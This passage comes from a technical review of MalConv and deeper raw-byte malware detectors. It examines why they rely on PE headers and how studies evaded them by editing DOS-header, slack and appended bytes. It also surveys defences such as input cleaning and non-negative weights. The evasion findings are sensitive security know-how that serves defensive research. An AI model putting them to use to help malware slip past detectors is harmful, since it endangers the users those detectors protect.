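The 2025 measurement by Perasso and colleagues compares the two networks more directly because both were trained on EMBER. The deeper network scored no higher than MalConv for relying on code (0.25 against 0.29), so depth alone did not shift attention towards code. The deeper network's smaller share on the DOS header fits the claim that it gives less weight to meaningless bytes. But the team did not measure the PE header, which holds most of the meaningful fields, so the comparison cannot show whether the deeper network used those fields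 better.

Depth may also help only when there is enough data. EMBER has 800,000 labelled files, and even Coull and Gardner's smaller training set was nine times as large. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), which Coull and Demetrio co-wrote, tested versions of the deeper network, some trained on EMBER and others on 16.3 million private files. On EMBER's test set, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the versions trained on EMBER detected 93% to 95% of malware, while those trained on the private files detected only 49% to 50%. The test favoured the EMBER versions, since their training and test files came from the same source, but the result is no evidence that more data produced better features.

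The same study offers some evidence that deeper networks use headers differently from MalConv. Changing only the 58 unused bytes of the DOS header was generally ineffective against the deeper networks, although MalConv was vulnerable to it. But changing everything before the PE header except the two values that Windows needs substantially reduced the deeper networks' detection rates, and the study suggests that they too had learned spurious correlations. This larger area includes the Rich header, so the effect might come from the clue that Coull and Gardner had identified, although the study did not test this.

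Input length is a further confound. The deeper network reads only the first 100 KB of a file, so evidence from "throughout" its input may still come from a small part near the front of the file. Ponte and colleagues trained it and a MalConv with a 2 MB input on identical data. MalConv scored slightly higher on test files from the same collection, with an F1 of 0.99 against 0.97. The deeper network did better on files from 2019 to 2022, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.52. It was also much more robust to altered malware, scoring 0.79 against 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

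Ponte and colleagues suspect that the short input explains at least some of the robustness, because content that attackers add often falls beyond the first 100 KB. The reason for the advantage on newer files is less clear. Better features could explain it, but so could headers. When discussing other detectors, the team suggests that header information changes less over the years than code and data do. If so, a short input dominated by the front of the file could help a network because the network relies more on headers.

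A smaller doubt is that the later versions of the deeper network may share a feature with MalConv, global pooling, that the 2019 network lacked. Coull and Gardner had blamed global pooling for part of MalConv's focus on headers, and their description of their own network mentions only pooling between the convolutional layers. Ponte and colleagues describe a version that ends with global max-pooling and global averaging in parallel, and Perasso and colleagues took their trained networks from the software library that Ponte and colleagues used.

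## Why training favours the header, and whether that is a mistake

MalConv and the deeper network both give headers more weight than their size would suggest, so one network's design alone probably doesn't explain it. The structure of PE files, the training process and the choice of training files all make header clues easy to learn. This doesn't settle whether learning them is a mistake, because a clue can predict the label well without having anything to do with what the malware does.

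### What makes the header easy to learn

Every PE file has a header, and its main fields always come in the same order. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* describes the header as the most structured and accessible part of a program, and says any method should learn a lot from it. Code is less regular, because functions can appear in any order as long as the addresses that refer to them are correct.

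MalConv's pooling step discards position, so the network has to recognise a header by its content rather than by its place in the file. The layout of the windows makes headers easier to recognise than code. A new window starts every 500 bytes, so a filter's weights line up with a pattern in the same way only if the pattern moves by a multiple of 500 bytes. The DOS header always starts at the first byte of the first window, and the PE header usually follows shortly after. A sequence of instructions can start at any of 500 positions within a window, and a filter that matches it at one position may miss it at another. This advantage for headers follows from the design, but its size is unknown.

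The windows are also wide enough for a single filter to respond to a particular mix of header fields, such as the linker version, flags and directory sizes.

Training provides only one label per file, from which the network must learn which of up to two million bytes matter. The 2017 paper contrasts this with translation networks and the audio generator WaveNet, which get feedback at almost every step because they predict the next word or sound sample. With so little feedback, a malware detector can find a clue that appears in a similar form in every file much more easily than one that appears in a few.

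Clues that a network learns early in training can also keep it from learning others. With cross-entropy, the usual two-class loss, the gradient at the network's final sum is p − y, where p is the score and y is 1 for malware and 0 for benign files. If an untrained network gives a malware file a score of 0.5, the gradient is −0.5. Once header clues have raised the score to 0.95, the gradient is only −0.05, a tenth of its original size, so the network has less to learn from in the rest of the file. Max-pooling strengthens this effect because gradients pass only through the windows it selects. This mechanism is an inference from how such networks train, and the attribution studies did not measure it.

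### How much the rest of the file has to offer

Raff's team found that most pieces of a program were poor training material. They trained networks on random pieces of 500, 1,000 or 10,000 bytes and gave each piece the label of the whole file. The networks reached up to 95% accuracy, but often only 65% to 80% on new data. On average, only one in ten became usable. The team concluded that much of a program is standard code that harmless and harmful programs share. Labelling such code "malware" because of the file it came from teaches a network to memorise it.

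A later experiment with similar pieces worked much better. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), a MalConv trained on random 512-byte chunks classifies a program by a majority vote of all its chunks. It classified 96.1% of the test files correctly, compared with 97.0% for a MalConv that took the whole file as input. A 1,024-byte header fills two chunks, while a 300,000-byte program has 586, so the header could change the result only if the vote was nearly tied. At least in this collection, the rest of the file contained enough evidence to classify programs accurately.

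The choice of test files may explain the difference. The 2024 test used newer files from the same collection as the training files, whereas Raff's team also tested their networks on files from other sources. Code fragments that recur throughout one collection would help a network only on test files from that collection.

Packing reduces the readable evidence outside the header. It also raises a file's entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look. The scale runs from 0 to 8, with compressed or encrypted content near the top. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the first 50,000 bytes of each program. It wrongly flagged 1.9% of benign files overall, but 14.2% of those with an entropy between 7 and 8. In the same range, it missed only 0.08% of malware. The network apparently uses high entropy itself as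 a sign of malware. This is consistent with packed content offering few other clues, but it does not show that the network relied on the header instead.

### Training on the header alone

Eljamal and Hendawi also trained a MalConv on the first 50,000 bytes, which reached 95.7% accuracy. Extending the transformer's input to 200,000 bytes raised its accuracy only from 98.1% to 98.5%. The front of the file therefore contained most of the useful signal in their data. But 50,000 bytes is about 50 times the size of a typical header, so much of that signal could have come from code.

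*Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas, 2017) tested the header more directly. Its networks took in only the 64-byte DOS header and the first 264 bytes of the PE header, 328 bytes in total. Those 264 bytes cover the signature, the COFF header and the optional header, and in 32-bit programs they also include the first 16 bytes of the section table. The input leaves out the DOS stub, the Rich header and the names of imported functions. The best network had four fully connected hidden layers.

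The table compares the balanced accuracy of this network with that of three other detectors trained on the same 400,000 files from an antivirus company. One of the three uses decision trees on 115 header fields that a parser extracted.

| Detector | Accuracy, VirusShare and Windows files | AUC | Accuracy, company's files | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header network | 90.8% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 91.4% |
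| Trees on header fields | 86.4% | 97.2% | 80.7% | 86.1% |
| MalConv | 88.1% | 98.5% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Byte n-grams, whole file | 87.0% | 98.4% | 92.5% | 97.9% |

The header network was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than MalConv on the files from VirusShare and Windows, but 5.9 points less accurate on the company's files. MalConv ranked the files better on both test sets, as measured by AUC, so the header network's lead on the first set came from the standard threshold, which suited MalConv less well.

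The header network's accuracy depended heavily on its threshold. On the VirusShare and Windows files, its accuracy swung widely during training, falling as low as 54.1%, while its AUC stayed high. After the researchers recalibrated the 54.1% version with 20 labelled files from the test set, its accuracy rose to 93.3%. A gap of 2.7 points is therefore a poor guide to which network had found better evidence. MalConv also improved with more data, reaching 94.0% and 90.9% on the two test sets after training on about 2 million files.

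The company's files are the more realistic test because they were meant to represent what is on customers' computers, and MalConv clearly leads there on both measures. Still, the header network's AUC was already high after one pass through the training data, as one would expect if header clues are the easiest to learn.

### Training without the header

These results show that the header is often enough to classify a file, but not that it is necessary. In the collection that Lucas and colleagues used, the rest of the file was enough too. Measuring what the header adds would require training the same network on the same files with and without the complete header. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

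Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*, stripped out header and debugging information that programs do not need to run, then retrained MalConv on the stripped files. Its AUC fell only from 88.5% to 87.0%, but the share of malware it detected at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 46.9% to 34.0%.

The 13-point drop is imprecise. The test set had 2,817 benign files, so the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate depended on about 28 of them. When the team also removed appended bytes and reset the filler between sections, the detection rate was 40.8%, even though the network had less information than after stripping alone. Random variation between training runs could explain a difference of this size. The benign files also all came from Windows installations, so the stripped information may have helped the network recognise Microsoft's software more than malware.

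In *Multimodal Techniques for Malware Classification*, Jiang and Stamp (2025) trained separate models on headers, sections and whole files to sort 2,114 malware files into five families. With counts of byte values as input, sections gave slightly better accuracy than headers, and whole files did about as well as sections. Their image-based comparison is less clear because the "sections" input was the 1,024 bytes starting at byte 324. In a small program with a standard layout, the first section starts at byte 1,024, so about two thirds of that input would be header and filler. The task also differs from detection, since a clue that separates two malware families may be useless for telling malware from harmless programs.

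### Learning "from Microsoft" instead of "benign"

Researchers can easily download malware, but harmless programs are harder to collect, partly because copyright restricts sharing them. Many researchers have therefore taken their harmless files from a clean Windows installation. Microsoft built most of those files, so a network can separate them from malware by learning to recognise Microsoft's software. It will then fail on harmless programs from anyone else.

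Raff and colleagues showed that a model can make this mistake using the header alone. They trained two kinds of decision-tree model on header fields, using malware from VirusShare and benign files, more than 99% of which came from Windows.

| Test files | Extra trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training files | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Antivirus company's files | 69.9% | 71.5% |
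| Open Malware (malware only) | 99.9% | 95.5% |

The high score in the third row is misleading because the test set has no benign files, so a model that flagged everything not made by Microsoft would also score close to 100%. The drop to about 70% on the antivirus company's files reveals the problem. Training on the company's files and testing on the others caused no such drop, so Raff's team trained MalConv only on the company's data.

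Benign files taken from Windows therefore cannot explain MalConv's reliance on the header in the original window count. The company's collection may still have had its own biases, as the 2017 paper acknowledges. Source bias is a more serious concern for studies that did train on Windows files, such as those by Abusnaina's team and by Sun and colleagues.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, distinguish two problems, both present here. Sampling bias means the collected data do not represent the real problem well enough. A spurious correlation is an artefact, unrelated to the security problem, that gives the model a shortcut for separating the classes. Here, the biased sample of benign files creates the shortcut, and the model learns it. Their example is an intrusion detector whose training attacks mostly come from one part of a network,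 so it learns a range of addresses instead of what an attack looks like. They found spurious correlations in 20% of 30 papers from leading security conferences.

### Three properties of a clue

The debate over header reliance often conflates three properties of a clue: whether it helps separate malware from benign files in the data, whether it reflects the program's malicious function, and whether it is hard for an attacker to change. The table rates four parts of the file on each property.

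| Clue | Predictive in the data | Tied to malicious function | Costly to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOS header's 58 unused bytes | Barely | No | No |
| Checksum | Somewhat | No | No |
| Signature directory | Strongly | No | Only if the detector verifies the signature |
| Import table | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The predictiveness ratings are based partly on the header study, which ranked fields by how much they helped decision trees separate the classes. The most important field gets a value of 1.

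Fields in the DOS header had an importance close to zero. The team also trained a recurrent network, which processes the header one byte at a time and assigns each byte a weight. The only DOS header bytes among its 70 most heavily weighted were the first and last bytes, which belong to the two values that Windows needs.

MalConv's sensitivity to the other 58 bytes is therefore the clearest case of a mistake, but it may not be a learned association. If these bytes hardly vary in the training files, training does little to determine how the score responds to unusual values. Such values could then change the score sharply even though the network never learned to associate them with malware.

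Coull and Gardner considered a checksum of zero a useful clue, although anyone can calculate the correct value. The checksum field was not among the ten most important in the header study.

The size of the signature table was the second most important field, with a value of 0.42. Being unsigned does not make a program harmful, so this field is evidence of who published the software more than of what it does. Abusnaina and colleagues list certificate information among the features that attackers cannot change at will. This is true when a detector verifies the signature, because a valid one requires a certificate. But anyone can write the few bytes of the table's directory entry, so a network that only detects the entry can be fooled.

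**The import table** has the closest connection to what a program does, because it names the Windows functions the program uses. The header study cites earlier detectors that used imported libraries and functions and had accuracies of around 90%. But harmless programs import many of the same functions, so imports are only partly connected to malice. A program's author can add names to the table fairly easily, but removing one the program needs breaks the program unless the author finds another way to reach the function. The header contains only the table's address and size, and the size had an importance of 0.12.

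The most important field was the flag that marks a file as a library. Libraries are not inherently safer than other programs, so the flag's importance probably reflects how many libraries each class contained. Yet an attacker cannot simply set the flag on a standalone program, because Windows would no longer run the file as one. A feature can therefore be predictive and hard to change without indicating malicious function.

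### Spurious correlation or rediscovered expertise

Demetrio and colleagues suggest that MalConv may give the header so much weight because of a spurious correlation between the label and the way headers are formed. They argue that malicious content typically sits in the code and data, so a detector that bases its verdict on the header is using the wrong part of the file. Arp and colleagues similarly write that a robust malware detector should pick up features related to malicious activity. The checksum and the signature directory both fail that standard, however well they predict the label.

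Location alone, though, is a poor test of whether a detector should rely on a feature. The header contains the address of the import table, which is some of the best evidence of what a program does. Code bytes can also change without affecting the program's behaviour, as Lucas and colleagues showed by replacing instructions with equivalent ones.

The opposing view is that networks that rely on headers rediscover what experts already use. In the header study, the recurrent network's 70 most heavily weighted bytes overlapped with nine of the ten fields that mattered most to the decision trees. The team took this as a sign that the network had learned reasonable features without being told what the fields were.

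The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the ten fields are four bytes long and can sit in either of two places, depending on whether the program is 32-bit or 64-bit, so 70 bytes picked at random from the 328 would hit about six of the ten fields. Three fields provide better evidence because each is a single flag in one particular byte. The network gave weight to all three, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

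Experts have also come to use more header information. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of 3.2 million files and a revised list of features for detectors. The new features include every field of the DOS header, the data directories, the Rich header, details of digital signatures and 88 kinds of parsing error or warning. The team includes Raff, Anderson and Roth, who know the criticism of MalConv well. Their choice shows that they expect these fields to be useful, but a detector built on expert features can learn the same shortcuts as one that reads raw bytes.

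It is also uncertain how long header clues stay useful. Abusnaina and colleagues suggest that they may help only for a while, because malware from the same period and category tends to share header values. But Ponte and colleagues suggest that headers change less over the years than code and data do. Neither team tested header fields separately over time.

Arp's team also points out that a correlation can be spurious in one setting and a valid signal in another, depending on what the system is for. If a detector ranks incoming files so that analysts know where to start, and malware authors have not adapted to it, a missing signature is useful evidence even though it is not malicious in itself. If the detector must withstand people who edit files to evade it, the same clue is a liability unless something verifies the signature. Learning to recognise Microsoft's software instead of harmless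 software is a mistake in both settings, because the clue does not work for harmless files from anyone else.

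## Why changed header bytes and appended content can flip the verdict

Two properties of MalConv make it easy to evade. The network gives weight to header bytes that Windows ignores, so anyone can change them without affecting the program. Its pooling step also discards position, so content appended to a file can influence the verdict as much as the original program can. A detector can have one of these weaknesses without the other.

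For both header changes and appended content, researchers report an evasion rate, the percentage of previously detected malware files that the network classifies as benign after the change. In most of these experiments, the researchers had full access to the network and used its gradients to choose the new bytes. The rates therefore apply more to a well-informed attacker than to a typical malware author.

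### Edits to the DOS header

Demetrio and colleagues followed up their attributions by changing only the 58 DOS header bytes that Windows ignores. They altered 60 malware files from two public collections, and 52 of them (87%) evaded the version of MalConv released with EMBER. The 58 bytes make up less than 0.01% of that network's 1 MB input.

The position of the changed header bytes may explain why so few of them have such a large effect. In a small program with a standard layout, they are in MalConv's first window, along with the COFF header and the optional header, and they supply 464 of the 4,000 input values that each filter uses to compute its response to that window. Changing these values can shift the responses of all 128 filters, including responses that mostly depend on other header fields. It can also close a filter's gate, whatever the other 442 bytes in the window contain.

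Dozens of filters per file can respond most strongly in the header, so disturbing one header window can change much of the evidence behind the verdict. If this explanation is right, changing the 58 bytes interferes with how the filters respond to more informative fields nearby. Demetrio's team did not trace which filters the edits affected, so this is an inference from the design.

Other MalConv models were much less sensitive. When Aryal's team overwrote one region at a time in 2024, edits to the DOS header had an evasion rate of only 9%. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports 0.1% for a MalConv trained on samples from a newer collection of 184,103 PE files.

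Chance cannot explain the gap between 87% and 9%, because the margin of error for 52 out of 60 files is only about 9 percentage points. The amount of editing probably doesn't explain it either, because the 2024 test covered the whole DOS header and more rounds of optimization barely helped. The edits to the optional header had also shown that the network's verdicts were not hard to flip in general.

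The training data are a more likely cause. EMBER's MalConv learned from hundreds of thousands of malicious and benign files. Aryal, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used 6,000 malware files and only 1,000 benign ones in *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*. Their MalConv reached 94% accuracy, but a detector that flagged every file would reach 86% on such a mix. The team's region test also used 6,000 malware files, so its training set may have been just as lopsided. A network trained on so few benign files could easily have learned different header clues than EMBER's MalConv did.

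Chance could also explain some of the gap, since training does little to constrain how a network responds to unusual values in bytes that hardly vary. Two networks could classify ordinary files equally well and still respond very differently to an edited DOS header. Training several MalConvs on the same files from different random starting weights, then testing them on the same edits, would be one way to check this.

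A network can resist edits to the DOS header and still rely on another shortcut rather than sensible features. Canale's MalConv resisted such edits, but at a threshold of 0.5 it wrongly flagged 29.9% of benign programs built with a set of tools missing from its training data, compared with 0.09% of those built with familiar tools. Canale concluded that the network had learned to recognize the build tools.

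*Adversarial EXEmples* compares more kinds of edit on 104 malware files. It sets each detector's threshold so that only 0.1% of benign files raise a false alarm. For MalConv, that threshold is 0.99, so a file whose score falls from 0.995 to 0.98 counts as evading detection. The 2019 test would still count that file as detected, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Besides changes to the larger area before the PE header, the deeper networks were vulnerable to two kinds of edit that insert content near the front of the file. One pushes back the PE header, and the other pushes back the sections. On average, the inserted content made up about 2% of their 100 KB input. The study suggests that these networks had learned to rely on patterns such as the checksum or the start of the code being in their usual places. If so, moving a meaningful field can mislead a detector as effectively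 as changing one that has no meaning.

### How an added window can lower the malware score

Appended content can change the verdict without removing any evidence of malware, because of the way max-pooling combines evidence.

Suppose pₖ is the strongest response of filter k in the original file, and aₖ is its response to an added window. After pooling, the filter's output is

p′ₖ = max(pₖ, aₖ)

The new output is either the same as before or higher. An added window can never reduce a filter's output, but some filters count as evidence that a file is benign. If uₖ is the weight of filter k in the final sum, the added window changes that sum by

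Σₖ uₖ (p′ₖ − pₖ)

The change is negative if the window mainly raises the outputs of filters with negative weights.

Suppose a network has two filters. The first has a weight of 2 and an output of 3, and the second has a weight of −2 and an output of 1. The sum is 6 − 2 = 4, which the sigmoid turns into a malware score of 0.98. Someone then adds a window to which the first filter responds with 1 and the second with 4. The first filter's output stays at 3, but the second's rises to 4. The sum becomes 6 − 8 = −2, and the score falls to 0.12.

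Unlike in this example, a real file rarely ends exactly at the end of a window, so the first appended bytes replace padding in a window that already contains part of the program. The responses to that window can fall as well as rise. Some versions of MalConv also have another layer, absent from the example, between pooling and the final score, so a filter's effect on the score is not a fixed weight, and a rise in its output can lower the score.

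Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, tested whether position matters. They added between 500 and 999 optimized bytes to each malware file, and about 99% of the files evaded their MalConv. They then moved the added bytes from the end of the file to the middle, keeping them aligned with the 500-byte windows, and all of the files still evaded detection. Bytes optimized for one malware file also worked in another 75% of the time.

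The team also plotted the network's responses along one file. After the change, the strongest response came from the added bytes, which the team called a "distraction" from the malicious part.

The 99% result is probably too high for a MalConv trained on complete files. The training malware came from the same headerless Microsoft collection that Sun and colleagues used, while the benign files came from a Windows 8.1 installation with added software. If those benign files kept their headers, the network may have learned to treat a header as a sign of a benign file. The malware in the evasion test had its headers intact, which would have made it easier to get it classified as benign.

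### How often appended content works

In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) appended up to 10,000 optimized bytes to each of 200 malware files, and 60% of the files evaded the MalConv network they trained. Random bytes had little effect. But they had only 13,195 files and used half of them for training. The network detected an average of 85% of the malware across three random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

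Suciu and colleagues suspected that results from such a small dataset might not apply to a production detector, so they compared three MalConvs. They trained the first on 8,598 files, to match the scale of the earlier study, used EMBER's as the second, and trained the third on 12.5 million files. For each network, they picked 400 malware files under 990,000 bytes that it detected. They then appended random bytes, bytes from the start of benign files, or bytes optimized with a single gradient calculation.

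Appending random bytes never evaded detection, no matter how many were added, which suggests the networks did not use file length as a clue. The table shows the evasion rates for the other two kinds of content.

| Bytes appended | Benign, small set | Benign, EMBER | Benign, 12.5 million | Optimized, small set | Optimized, EMBER | Optimized, 12.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 13% | 13% |
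| 2,000 | 5% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 33% | 71% |

Surprisingly, the network with the most training data was the easiest to evade with optimized bytes. Suciu's team argues that more data teaches a network longer patterns, so a single gradient calculation gives more information about how to change many bytes together. The small network's 1% evasion rate is therefore not evidence of robustness. It was a poor detector, with an AUC of 82% on the large test set, compared with 97% for the network trained on 12.5 million files. The team expected recalculating the gradient after each byte change to raise the evasion rate.

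The results for benign bytes bear more directly on header reliance, because those bytes include the headers. Adding them flipped only 1% to 2% of verdicts in the two better-trained networks. Many more should have flipped if a benign header were strong evidence wherever it appeared. The malware's own header remained in the file and could still produce the strongest response for many filters.

Misalignment may also have weakened the effect of the copied headers. A real header starts at the beginning of a window, but an appended one usually starts partway through, where the filters' weights no longer line up with its fields. PE files without an overlay usually have a length that is a multiple of 512 bytes, so a header appended to one would start exactly on a 500-byte boundary in only about one file in 125. Optimized bytes avoid this problem because the optimization adapts them to their position.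 Suciu's team did not test alignment, so its share of the effect is unknown.

The small network was more vulnerable to benign bytes, at up to 9%. Suciu's team took this as a sign of overfitting, since a network that has memorized pieces of its benign training files may respond strongly when one of those pieces appears in malware.

### Why the published rates disagree

Suciu's team also reimplemented the method from Kolosnjaji's team, but none of the altered files evaded detection. One known difference is that Kolosnjaji's team padded short files with zeros, while Suciu's team used MalConv's special padding symbol. Suciu's team found that some appended bytes kept cycling through the same values instead of settling on a better one.

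Aryal and colleagues got a result in between, with a similar method evading their MalConv 16% of the time and MalConv2, a successor by Raff's team that accepts longer files, 4% of the time. They suggest that their rates may be lower than 60% because they limited optimization to three rounds, compared with 20 in the original study. A second optimization method raised the rates to 41% and 55%, respectively. Both methods attacked the same networks, so these differences reflect the quality of the search more than the strength of the detector.

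Max-pooling makes the search difficult. If an added window does not produce the strongest response for any filter, a small change to its bytes does not change the score. The gradient is then zero, so it gives a gradient-based method no direction to follow. *Adversarial EXEmples* reports this problem for content inserted before the first section. MalConv's gradient there was mostly zero, and the gradient-based method was much less effective than on the other networks. But a search that used only the network's scores succeeded with the same kind of edit.

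The study attributes the zero gradients to MalConv's focus on the header, which is consistent with the pooling explanation. If header windows supply most of the winning responses, gradients mostly flow through those windows. A gradient-based method can therefore have a low evasion rate because it got stuck, even if the network is vulnerable.

The same caution applies to the most recent figures. Canale found that random or benign padding evaded MalConv at most 1% of the time. Optimized padding evaded it 2.6% of the time with 1 KB and 16.8% with 10 KB. These rates are well below those for Suciu's two better-trained networks. One possible reason is that Canale's network separated malware from benign files almost perfectly, detecting 99.92% of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If it scored most malware far above the threshold, added content would have more evidence to outweigh.

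### Slack bytes and content inside the file

Slack bytes offer less room than the end of a file, but each one can have more effect than an appended byte. By changing only slack bytes, Suciu and colleagues reached an evasion rate of 15% against EMBER's MalConv, with an average of 291 bytes changed, and 28% against the network trained on 12.5 million files, with an average of 1,117 changed. The average file had about 2,000 slack bytes.

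Suciu's team needed about 500 appended bytes to reach the same rate on EMBER's network. On the larger network, changing about 1,000 slack bytes gave a rate of 27%, while appending the same number gave about 20%. The team attributes the advantage of slack bytes to context. Slack bytes share a window with real content, so an edit can build on an existing pattern, while appended bytes have to form a new one. The 58 bytes in the DOS header have the same advantage, and the bytes next to them are the most influential part of the file.

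Changing slack bytes can still achieve less because a file has a limited number of them. On EMBER's MalConv, the gradients for slack bytes were also very small, which suggests that these bytes had little influence on the score. That fits the small share of attribution that Perasso and colleagues later measured for slack in malware.

Aryal's team compared appended content with content added inside the sections. The highest evasion rate against MalConv was 96% for .rdata, compared with 41% for appending. The comparison involves more than position, so this gap does not necessarily show that position matters. The team tested .rdata on 145 files with a large enough section, and appending on 500 others chosen without that condition. Some appended content also fell beyond MalConv's 2 MB limit. Inserting content in the middle of a file also moves everything behind it, so the original evidence may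 line up differently with the windows, whereas appending leaves that evidence where it was.

Plots of MalConv's average responses support the idea that windows compete. In unaltered malware, the responses were highest at the start of the file, where the headers are, and fairly even elsewhere. Optimized content in .data and .rdata produced much higher responses than any other part of the file. When the optimized content was in .text, where the method worked less well, the header's response became stronger instead. But the plots show responses before pooling, and a strong response can push the score in either direction.

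### Append evasion is not simply header reliance

A MalConv that gave no weight to headers would still take the maximum over all windows, so appended content could still change its verdict. Kreuk and colleagues tested nearly this case. Their training malware had no headers, so their network could not have learned what malware headers look like, yet about 99% of the files evaded it. Lucas and colleagues also evaded networks trained without headers, but by changing code.

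Header reliance can make append evasion harder. If the header contains strong evidence of malware, that evidence remains after appending, and the new content has to outweigh it. *Adversarial EXEmples* gives this as the reason appending can require as much as 10 KB to work against MalConv. In Canale's tests, the two weaknesses differed clearly, with rates of 0.1% for DOS header edits and 16.8% for 10 KB of optimized padding.

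The benchmark by Ponte and colleagues allows a broader comparison because all 30 of its detectors were trained on the same data. Its robustness score combines results for edits to the DOS header and several kinds of added content. MalConv scored 0.18, and NGramConv, which also has a single convolutional layer followed by global max-pooling, scored 0.06. Both scored far below the deeper network with the short input.

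Max-pooling cannot be the whole explanation, though. A network modelled on AvastNet averages its final responses instead, and its robustness score was only 0.01. Added content can also shift an average, because it changes the values being averaged. That network was a weak detector even on unchanged files, with an F1 of 0.78, so its robustness score is weak evidence about pooling. EMBER's decision trees had the highest robustness score, 0.80.

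### From one detector to another

An attacker usually has no access to a commercial product's gradients. One alternative is to optimize a file against a different network and hope that it also evades the product. Suciu's team tested this kind of transfer between EMBER's MalConv and their own, in both directions and for both appended and slack bytes. In each test, at most two of 400 files evaded the second network. The two networks had the same basic architecture, so their different training data were enough to block the transfer. The team optimized the files in a single step and left stronger methods for later work.

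*Adversarial EXEmples* found that some edits transfer between networks better than others. The 58-byte edit had about as little effect as random bytes on networks other than the one it was optimized for. The larger edit before the PE header lowered MalConv's detection rate even when the researchers had optimized it on another network, which they took as further evidence of header reliance. Edits that moved existing content generally lowered the detection rates of all the raw-byte networks. These edits may transfer because they disrupt the usual file layout, which every network learned from similar programs, and so depend less on one network's exact weights.

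None of the transferred changes affected EMBER's decision trees. Raw byte values make up only a small part of the features those trees use, and the edits left most of the others unchanged. However, in an earlier study by Demetrio's team, adding content from benign software reduced the trees' detection rate to below 20%.

A recent test also found little transfer from MalConv. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), gradient-based changes of the kind used against MalConv evaded a different detector only 0.3% of the time, which the study attributes to a mismatch between the two models' features. Adding material from benign programs worked much better, evading the detector up to 50.8% of the time. Adding two sections had a 39.0% evasion rate, while adding two groups of imports had only a 2.9% rate. The researchers could query the target detector for these attacks,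 so the higher rates do not measure transfer.

According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), some newer evasion studies change a program's control flow (the order in which its instructions can run) because defences against byte-level changes have matured.

### What limits these evasions

Appended content can affect the score only if it falls within the part of the file that the network reads. In Suciu's sample of 200 malware files, 13% were larger than MalConv's 2 MB limit, so appending content to them would have no effect. The evasion tests used only files smaller than 990,000 bytes. If the 71% evasion rate also held for files between that size and 2 MB, the rate for all detected malware would be about 62%. The deeper network has a limit of 100 KB, so far fewer files have room for appended content.

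Edits to the DOS header fit in a file of any size, but they are conspicuous because the ignored bytes are nearly the same in most programs. Demetrio and colleagues note that a human expert would not be fooled and could easily replace the altered header with a normal one. The presence of appended content is a weaker sign of tampering, since installers and signed programs also have data after the last section. In tests by Kreuk's team, the added bytes raised the average entropy only from 3.75 to 4.1, well below the level that suggests compression or encryption.

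All of these rates apply to static detectors. The edits are meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so they do not help the malware evade a detector that monitors what it does when it runs.

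## Defences that reduce header reliance or limit its cost

A defence can stop header edits from evading detection without reducing the network's reliance on the header. Cleaning the input undoes some edits before classification, and voting schemes limit how much any one part of a file can affect the result. Other defences restrict the network's weights, train it on altered malware or change its architecture.

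### Cleaning the file before classification

The simplest defence removes the attacker's control over bytes that have no function. Before the network receives a file, a parser can write standard values into the 58 DOS header bytes that Windows ignores, fill the slack with zeros and cut off the overlay. If an attacker edited only those parts, the cleaned file is identical to the cleaned original, so the verdict cannot change. This would stop the 58-byte edit that evaded EMBER's MalConv 87% of the time.

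Replacing the ignored bytes in the DOS header with standard values is safer than replacing them with zeros. These bytes hardly vary in ordinary programs, so a network may respond unpredictably to zeros there. Cleaning the training files in the same way would also prevent a mismatch between training and use.

Dropping the overlay has a more serious drawback, because some programs read part of their content from it and a detector that discards it misses anything malicious there.

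Cleaning also leaves in place most of what the network responds to. Perasso and colleagues found that the DOS header and slack together accounted for 16% of MalConv's squared attribution in malware and 31% in benign files. They did not measure the PE header's share, and a cleaner cannot overwrite most of that header's fields because Windows needs them. It could standardise fields that only describe how the program was built, such as the timestamp, but these can help detect malware. When Abusnaina's team retrained MalConv on files stripped of such information, it detected less malware.

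Attackers can also edit some PE header fields without breaking the program. In *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) made such edits to malware, and 26.5% of 200 files evaded their MalConv. Resetting the DOS header would not stop these edits.

The designer of a cleaner also has to anticipate what attackers will change. *Adversarial EXEmples* makes this point about its own edits, which enlarge the DOS header or move the first section further into the file. Resetting the usual 58 bytes of the DOS header does not restore the original layout.

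A more drastic option is to set every non-executable byte to zero. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) reports that in earlier work this greatly reduced evasion through added content and kept accuracy high. Taken literally, it would also remove the headers and the names of imported functions. Attackers could still get around it by disguising which bytes are executable.

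Masking works less well for code, where the defender cannot tell which instructions matter. Lucas's team hid a random 25% of the executable bytes. This lowered the evasion rate of code displacement from 86% to 65%, but it also lowered the share of malware detected at a 0.1% false alarm rate from 96% to 56%.

### Weights that cannot count in a file's favour

Appended content can lower an ordinary MalConv's score because some filters count as evidence that a file is benign. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, removed this possibility by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. The score is then

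σ(Σₖ uₖpₖ + b), with every uₖ ≥ 0

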